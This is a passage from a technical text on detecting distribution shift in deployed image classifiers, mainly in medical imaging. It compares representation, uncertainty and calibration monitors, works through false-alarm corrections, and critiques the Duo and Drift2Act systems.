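Collecting the reference data at the same time as the recent data can keep some changes over time from causing false alarms. Shekhar and Ramdas show that their betting test remains valid when both distributions change, as long as the two are equal at every step, whereas a permutation test generally does not apply. A hospital could use this to compare a new scanner with an old one still in use. If it assigned patients to the two scanners at random, seasonal changes would affect both groups equally and would not cause extra false alarms.

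## The argument for combining monitors, premise by premise

Engineers who know that every monitor misses some shifts can run several at once. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Each monitor misses some shifts.
2. Different monitors miss different shifts.
3. False alarms stay under control when the monitors are joined.
4. The pattern of alarms helps to identify the kind of shift.

If monitors miss different shifts, combining them can detect more shifts than any single monitor can. This is an improvement only if the combination does not also raise more false alarms. The claim about patterns is independent of the rest, because a combination could detect more shifts without revealing anything about their causes.

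### What each monitor detects and misses

The table collects results from the earlier sections for MMD on representations, mean entropy and ECE. Only ECE needs recent labels.

| Change | Representation (MMD) | Uncertainty (entropy) | Calibration (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faint border that affects no prediction | Detects if the representation reflects it | Misses | Misses |
| More hard inputs, with accuracy still equal to confidence | Detects | Detects | Misses |
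| The hospital retires the first of two scanners | Detects if the representation reflects the scanner | Misses | Detects with hundreds of labels |
| Label shift | Often weak | Detects only if confidence differs between classes | Detects if classes overlap |
| Pure concept shift | Misses | Misses | Detects |
| New inputs with the same representations as familiar ones | Misses | Misses | Detects if accuracy changes |
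| A small change in the directions that affect the outputs | May miss | May detect | May detect |

Each column contains misses, and no two columns are the same. But the table does not show how often each kind of change occurs, and a monitor that detects only rare changes may not be worth running.

The case for including entropy is the weakest of the three. The last row is the only one where it might detect a change that MMD misses on a window of ordinary size. In the other rows, its main advantage is speed. For example, it needed 25 inputs to detect a large rise in the share of hard inputs. Entropy can also miss label shift completely. If a two-class network is 95% confident about every image, the entropy is 0.20 nats whether the network predicts disease or health, so doubling the disease rate does not change it. BBSD, the two-sample test on output probabilities, would detect that change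 because more images would have a high probability of disease.

### Evidence that the misses differ

The most direct evidence comes from Roschewitz and colleagues' study of shift identification. They used networks that detect pneumonia in two collections of chest radiographs, a network that grades breast density in mammograms from six scanners, and a network that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs pooled from three public datasets.

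They created label shifts by resampling the test images to change the class frequencies, which leaves P(X|Y) fixed, as label shift requires. (The longer version of the paper mistakenly gives P(Y|X) as fixed, and the conference version corrects this.) They created covariate shifts by changing the share of women, the mix of scanners or the mix of source datasets. They sampled each shift 200 times, with up to 1,000 test images and 1,000 to 4,000 reference images.

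For each sample, they ran BBSD on the network's outputs and an MMD permutation test on 32 principal components of an encoder's features. The table gives detection rates on PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest radiographs, with 1,000 test images:

| Test | Pneumonia rises from 4% to 20% | Share of women falls from 51% to 25% | Share of one scanner falls from 42% to 25% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
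| BBSD on outputs | 100% | 5% | 75% | 60% |
| MMD on features | 65% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Both combined | – | – | – | About 100% |

BBSD detected the shift in sex no more often than it would raise false alarms. In every dataset, it was the best test for label shift but did substantially worse than most feature tests on covariate shifts. On the mammograms, with 250 examinations of four images each, it detected 25% of the scanner shifts, while every feature test except the one with a random encoder detected at least 80%.

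#### The choice of encoder

The feature test's performance depended on which network supplied the features. Roschewitz and colleagues compared an encoder with random weights, one trained to classify ImageNet photographs, the encoder inside the deployed network, and two trained with SimCLR, a self-supervised method. SimCLR uses no labels and teaches a network to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same image. One SimCLR encoder was trained on ImageNet and the other on medical images of the same type as the test images.

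The self-supervised encoders detected 85% of the shifts in patient sex with 250 radiographs and all of them with 1,000. Neither the deployed network's encoder nor the supervised ImageNet encoder detected a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25% in the other radiograph collection, even with large samples. Information about sex is of little use for finding pneumonia, so a network trained for that task may not keep it. More surprisingly, the self-supervised encoder trained on ordinary photographs was sometimes better than the one trained on medical images, so a hospital could use an existing encoder without training its own.

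A reviewer of the conference paper asked whether some characteristics might be missing from these encoders' features altogether. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that the self-supervised encoders had beaten the supervised ones on every covariate shift they tested. That is good evidence for their choice of encoder, but the features could still lack characteristics that the experiments did not cover.

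#### How much the combination adds

Duo, Roschewitz and colleagues' combined detector, runs BBSD and MMD with the self-supervised ImageNet features and applies a Bonferroni correction to all the p-values. It detected nearly every shift in more than 80% of the 1,000-image samples. One of the two tests sometimes did better alone, and Roschewitz and colleagues claim only that Duo does best on average. The average depends on the mix of shifts tested. Judging by the PadChest experiment, a hospital that expected only changes of scanner would gain nothing from Duo, because MMD alone detected them all.

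Kore and colleagues found a smaller benefit in their radiographs from Ontario. Their combined monitor was usually more sensitive than the autoencoder's representation alone, but only slightly more sensitive than the network's outputs alone. One plausible reason is that their network predicts 14 findings, so its outputs probably contain more information about the patient than a single probability of pneumonia. Another is that their autoencoder may produce less useful features than a self-supervised encoder.

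The two teams also combined the signals differently. Kore and colleagues' single MMD test avoids dividing the allowed false-alarm rate among several tests. But when a kernel measures distance over all the numbers at once, whichever set of numbers is larger or varies more can dominate the result.

Choosing the best single monitor in advance is also hard, because it varied with the network and the dataset in Almansour and Tonguz's aerial-image tests. An engineer who does not know which shift is coming therefore has a reason to run more than one monitor, even if one turns out to have been enough.

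### If the outputs come from the representation, why test both?

The strongest objection to combining monitors is that a network computes its outputs from its representation, so any shift that changes the outputs must also change the representation. With a characteristic kernel and unlimited data, MMD on the representation would detect every shift that BBSD or an entropy monitor could detect, which would make the output monitor redundant.

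This reasoning is correct, but real windows are finite. Suppose a representation has 1,000 independent activations with standard deviation 1, the output depends on only one of them, and a shift moves that activation's mean by 1. With 100 inputs per window, the MMD test described earlier misses this shift more than half the time, because the noise from the other 999 activations hides it. A test on the relevant activation alone almost never misses it, because the shift is seven times the standard error of the difference in means, which is 0.14. A test restricted to the outputs discards information, but for shifts that affect the outputs, most of what it discards is noise.

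The experiments support this. Roschewitz and colleagues tested MMD on the deployed network's own features, from which the network computes its outputs, and BBSD still detected label shifts significantly better than MMD did. In the replication by Badea and colleagues, only the logit test detected any of the changes to the logits, although their null-space experiment had the opposite result.

In practice, the outputs often depend on information that the representation monitor does not test. Badea and colleagues tested only 64 principal components, and the discarded ones can also affect the outputs. Duo takes its features from a separate encoder that is not used for the prediction. The objection therefore does not apply to either design, even with unlimited data.

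Some combinations of monitors can help only by increasing power. Adding an entropy monitor to BBSD is one example, because entropy is a function of the output probabilities that BBSD already tests. No experiment described here measured how much power the entropy monitor adds.

Calibration depends on labels, and no representation contains the labels of the recent window. Even a perfect test on the representation would miss a pure concept shift, so the argument for adding a calibration monitor holds at any sample size, although the monitor itself needs enough labels to work.

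### The price of a joint alarm

Suppose an engineer runs two monitors, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and responds if either raises an alarm. If the monitors are independent, the combined false-alarm rate is 9.75%. A Bonferroni correction lowers each monitor's rate to 2.5%, which keeps the combined rate at or below 5%.

The cost is lower power. Take a monitor whose statistic is normal with standard deviation 1, and which raises an alarm when the statistic is high. At a level of 5%, the threshold is 1.645. A shift that moves the mean to 2.49 is then detected with probability 0.80. At 2.5%, the threshold rises to 1.96 and the power falls to 0.70. The table extends this calculation to more monitors, for a shift that only one of them can detect:

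| Monitors sharing the 5% | Level of each | Power of the one that can detect the shift | Extra data needed to restore 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | – |
| 2 | 2.5% | 70% | 27% |
| 3 | 1.67% | 64% | 43% |
| 5 | 1% | 56% | 62% |

This loss is moderate compared with missing a shift altogether. When only one of two monitors can detect a shift, the other still adds a small chance of an alarm by luck, which brings the joint power to about 71%. A single monitor has 80% power against the shifts it can detect and only 5% against the rest, so a second monitor is worth adding if more than about one shift in eight is visible only to it. If both monitors can detect a shift equally well and their errors are independent, the joint power is 91%, so combining them helps in that case too.

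When Badea and colleagues lowered the significance level from 5% to 1%, as a Bonferroni correction for five monitors would, the share of image alterations detected fell from 97% to 90% for the representation test and from 52% to 42% for the logit test. Each of these MMD statistics took only about 1 to 2 milliseconds to compute once the network had processed a window of 200 images.

#### Spending the false-alarm budget well

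A Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when monitors duplicate each other. For a two-class network, Duo corrects for three p-values, one for each class and one for MMD. But the two class probabilities always add up to 1, so their Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests give the same result. Dropping one of these two tests would raise the level for each remaining test from 1.67% to 2.5% without losing any information.

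Testing inactive outputs is also wasteful. In Badea and colleagues' public networks, 7 of the 18 outputs were effectively constant. Testing all 18 separately would require a significance level of 0.28% for each, compared with 0.45% if only the 11 active outputs were tested.

When monitors overlap only partly, a permutation threshold for the largest of their statistics accounts for the correlation, but the benefit can be small. If two normal statistics have a correlation of 0.5, this threshold raises the power in the example from 70% to only about 72%. For continuous monitoring, engineers can average several e-processes. The average of two is at least 20 when one of them reaches 40, whatever the value of the other.

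A correction cannot fix a monitor that is invalid on its own. Duo's false-alarm rate was close to 5% on every dataset except the mammograms, where both Duo and BBSD raised too many false alarms. This is probably because each examination has four images of the same woman, whose predicted breast densities are strongly correlated. The standard formula for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test assumes that every image is independent, whereas the MMD test kept the four images together when it shuffled. Using one average prediction per examination would probably remove most of the excess. Roschewitz and colleagues instead attribute the excess to chance differences between small samples in a task with very unequal classes, but a valid test already allows for such differences.

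#### Harmless alarms

A joint alarm also goes off for every harmless shift that any of its monitors detects. The false-alarm rate excludes these alarms because it covers only periods without a shift. Suppose that over 52 weeks, 2 weeks contain a harmful shift, 10 contain a harmless one and 40 contain no shift. If the representation monitor detects every shift, a joint alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate will go off about 14 times, and only 2 of those times will be for a harmful shift. Adding a calibration monitor that responds only to harmful shifts does not remove any of the other 12 alarms.

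Requiring both monitors to raise an alarm has the opposite effect. If they are independent, each can run at a level of 22% and the joint false-alarm rate will still be 5%. But when only one can detect a shift, the other must raise an alarm by chance, and the power in the example falls to about 21%. Under this rule, a pure concept shift will also almost never cause an alarm if one of the monitors does not use labels.

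Badea and colleagues recommend neither rule. They argue that the layers measure different things, so their alarms should not be treated as interchangeable. If only the representation raises an alarm, engineers should check the scanners, preprocessing and source of the images. They should recalibrate or return to an older model only when the outputs, delayed labels or a rule agreed in advance support it. This seems a better way to handle harmless alarms than any joint threshold, but it works only if the pattern of alarms is informative.

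### Reading the kind of shift from the pattern

The patterns in the table at the start of this section can narrow the list of possible causes, but they often cannot reduce it to one. If ECE rises while the representations and entropies stay the same, a concept shift is a natural explanation, but the same pattern appears when a hospital retires a scanner and the representation does not reflect which scanner made the image. Similarly, a rise in both MMD and entropy could come from a larger share of hard inputs or from a new kind of noise.

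#### Separating label shift from covariate shift

Roschewitz and colleagues go beyond comparing alarms. Their procedure estimates how much of a shift a change in class frequencies could explain, then tests what remains:

1. Run Duo. If it raises no alarm, report no shift.
2. Estimate the class frequencies in the recent window from the network's outputs.
3. Resample the labeled reference images to match those frequencies.
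4. Repeat the MMD test on the features. If the difference is no longer significant, report label shift.
5. If it is still significant, a covariate shift is present. Check BBSD before and after the resampling. If an output difference was significant before and has disappeared, report a mixed shift. Otherwise, report covariate shift alone.

For step 2, let w_j be the new frequency of class j divided by the old one, and let p_j(x) be the network's calibrated probability for class j. Under label shift, the correct weights satisfy

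old frequency of class i = average over recent inputs of [p_i(x) / Σ_j w_j p_j(x)].

The method searches for the weights that come closest to satisfying this equation for every class. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and 90% of diseased images and 10% of healthy ones look suspicious. A calibrated network gives a suspicious image a 50% probability of disease and any other image 1.2%. If the share of suspicious images rises from 18% to 26%, weights of 2 for disease and 0.89 for health satisfy the equation, so the estimated disease rate doubles to 20%.

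The procedure correctly identified 85% of label shifts on average with 500 test images and 95% with 1,000. For changes of scanner or source dataset, it averaged 89% with 500 images (or 250 mammography examinations). Mixed shifts were harder to identify, with an average of 85% at 1,000 images and a range from 75% for combined changes in sex and pneumonia rate on PadChest to 100% for the retinal photographs. The conference version by Roschewitz and colleagues, which leaves out one radiograph collection, reports averages of 91% for label shift, 87% for covariate shift and 75% for mixed shift at 500 images.

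These are good results for a method that uses no new labels, but the procedure has two weaknesses. Step 4 treats a non-significant result as evidence that no covariate shift remains, but in a small window such a result may only mean that the test lacks power. The procedure can also mistake a covariate shift for a mixed one. Suppose the disease rate stays at 10%, but a new scanner makes more healthy images look suspicious, so that suspicious images again make up 26%. The estimated disease rate is again 20%. Resampling the reference images removes the difference in outputs, but the features still differ because of the scanner, so the procedure reports a mixed shift.

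If this mistake led engineers to correct the predictions for a higher disease rate, they would raise the probability for a suspicious image from 50% to 69%, when the true figure with the new scanner is 35%. Roschewitz and colleagues say identification matters because the right correction for one shift can be harmful for another. However, as another reviewer noted, they did not apply any corrections after identifying the shifts, so the study does not show that identification improves predictions.

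The procedure cannot distinguish a change of patients from a change of scanner, since both are covariate shifts. Image headers and patient records can help separate the two. It also has no category for concept shift, which would require labels to detect.

#### Drift2Act

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, use all three kinds of monitor to decide how to respond to a shift. Their system, Drift2Act, compares the latest 256 inputs with 2,048 reference inputs. Its main signals are MMD on the representations, the change in mean entropy and the change in ECE, which it computes from whatever labels have arrived. The full version also measures how well a classifier can separate the two sets of inputs and the largest MMD within any one subgroup.

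Drift2Act uses these signals to maintain a belief, which assigns a probability to each of four states: no shift, covariate shift, concept shift and subgroup shift. At each step, it adjusts the old belief for the chance that the state has changed, multiplies each state's probability by how well that state fits the new signals, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

For example, suppose the belief starts at 94% for no shift and 2% for each of the three other states, and then only ECE rises. A trained model scores the fit of the signals at 0.80 for concept shift, 0.10 for subgroup shift and 0.05 for each of the other two states. The belief in concept shift rises from 2% to 24%, and a second reading with the same scores raises it to 83%.

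The belief affects which action the system takes. A table of expected benefits gives 0.70 for adapting the network to unlabeled inputs under covariate shift but only 0.30 under concept shift. For requesting labels, the figures are 0.25 and 0.75. If the belief is 80% covariate and 20% concept shift, adaptation has the higher expected benefit, 0.62 against 0.35. If the two probabilities are reversed, requesting labels wins by 0.65 to 0.38. (The system also subtracts the cost of each action.)

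The risk certificate is a separate safety check that does not depend on identifying the shift. It labels a random sample from the last 1,024 inputs whose labels could have arrived and calculates an upper bound on the model's error rate on those inputs. If the bound exceeds 20%, the system sends some inputs to a fallback, such as human review, instead of predicting automatically, and schedules retraining or a return to an older model.

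#### What the results show about the signals

Lamaakal and colleagues tested the system on tumor images from a sequence of hospitals (Camelyon17), on pictures in a sequence of styles such as sketches and paintings (DomainNet), and on an artificial stream based on CIFAR-10. A violation is a step at which the error rate of the automatic predictions exceeds 20%. The table shows what happened when they removed parts of the system, with times in steps:

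| Version | Camelyon17: violations / detection delay / recovery time | DomainNet: violations / detection delay / recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0 / 20 / 62 | 1 / 24 / 88 |
| One drift score instead of a belief | 4 / 21 / 90 | 6 / 25 / 128 |
| No forced fallback | 6 / 20 / 88 | 9 / 24 / 142 |
| MMD as the only signal | 3 / 24 / 83 | 5 / 29 / 121 |
| Alarms without any response | 46 / 22 / 210 | 63 / 28 / 260 |

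Most of the improvement over plain alarms comes from responding at all. All the methods in the main comparison used the same signals, so the comparison does not measure the value of combining those signals.

The signals are tested only by the MMD-only version, which removes the other four at once. Lamaakal and colleagues conclude that some shifts affect uncertainty and calibration more than they affect the representation. That may be true, but the extra delay of four or five steps could equally come from losing the classifier or the subgroup signal. Measuring what entropy and ECE contribute would have required removing each one separately.

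They also ran these removals only on Camelyon17 and DomainNet, where the shifts are changes of hospital or style. Only the artificial stream was designed to contain covariate, concept and subgroup shifts, so telling them apart could be properly tested only there. The paper does not report how accurate the belief was on any of the streams. Results were better with a belief than with a single score, which suggests that the belief is useful but does not show that it usually identifies the right kind of shift.

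#### Synthetic episodes

Drift2Act learns what each kind of shift looks like from 200 artificial episodes per dataset. For covariate shift, it changes the stain, blur or noise in the images. For concept shift, it mainly permutes the labels and leaves the inputs unchanged. For subgroup shift, it alters the images in one subgroup instead of changing the subgroups' shares of the data.

In most of these episodes, then, a concept shift never affects MMD or entropy. A real concept shift often comes with a change in the inputs, as when a hospital changes its diagnostic criteria and its scanner in the same month. The system would probably classify that as covariate shift and favor adaptation without labels, which is the wrong response to the new criteria. It also has no state for mixed shift or label shift, so it has to assign those to one of its existing states. Guillory and colleagues found that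 relations fitted on artificial corruptions often failed on natural shifts, which is another reason for caution. The artificial test stream, by contrast, is too similar to the training episodes, because it uses much the same alterations.

Two details of the signals could also distort the belief. The recent window moves forward one input at a time, so successive readings share 255 of their 256 inputs. The update counts each reading as new evidence, so a single chance fluctuation could make the system almost certain of a shift within a few steps. The ECE signal, by contrast, understates recent changes because it uses every label received so far. If 1,000 labels come from before a concept shift and 100 from after it, a true rise in ECE of 0.16 appears as a rise of about 0.015.

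#### The risk certificate

The certificate has a more basic problem. It adds a margin to the observed error rate to allow for chance, and for n labels at step t the margin is

√[ln(π²n²/(6δ_t)) / (2n)], with δ_t = 6δ/(π²t²) and δ = 0.05.

The system requests at most 64 labels for each check. The margin for 64 labels is 0.31 at the first step and 0.45 by step 1,000. Even if all 64 predictions were correct, the upper bound would exceed the limit of 0.20, and the system would have to use the fallback at every step. With no mistakes, it would need about 180 labels at the first step and 370 at step 1,000 to get below the limit.

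Yet the paper reports that the full system intervened in only 10% of the steps where Camelyon17 predictions were already safe. The experiments must therefore have used a tighter bound or more labels than the paper describes. Checking the error rate on a random sample is a sound idea, but the reported violation counts are not good evidence for this version of it.

#### Testing each signal separately

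*When to Adapt* (2026) reports the kind of comparison that Drift2Act lacks, for a system that labels every region of an image and adapts when the type of scene changes. It combines three signals: a change in the look of the images, a mismatch between the current adaptation and the new images, and a drift in their content. The table gives the average number of adaptations per sequence of eight scene types, and the accuracy, measured as the overlap between predicted and true regions:

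| Signals used | Adaptations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Look | 10.8 | 44.9 |
| Mismatch | 1 | 43.2 |
| Content | 12.4 | 45.3 |
| Look and mismatch | 1 | 42.9 |
| Look and content | 3.1 | 43.5 |
| Mismatch and content | 14.4 | 45.5 |
| All three | 4.1 | 44.7 |

Adapting on every image gave an accuracy of 46.0. The combination was 0.6 points less accurate than the content signal alone, but it needed only a third as many adaptations. In this system, combining signals mainly helped to avoid unnecessary adaptations, not to detect more shifts.

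The mismatch signal was almost useless alone, but adding it to the other two raised accuracy by 1.2 points and required one more adaptation per sequence. This gain would not have appeared if each signal had been tested only by itself, or if several had been removed at once, as in the MMD-only version of Drift2Act. The accuracy differences are small, however, and none of the three signals uses labels, so the experiment cannot show what a calibration monitor would add.
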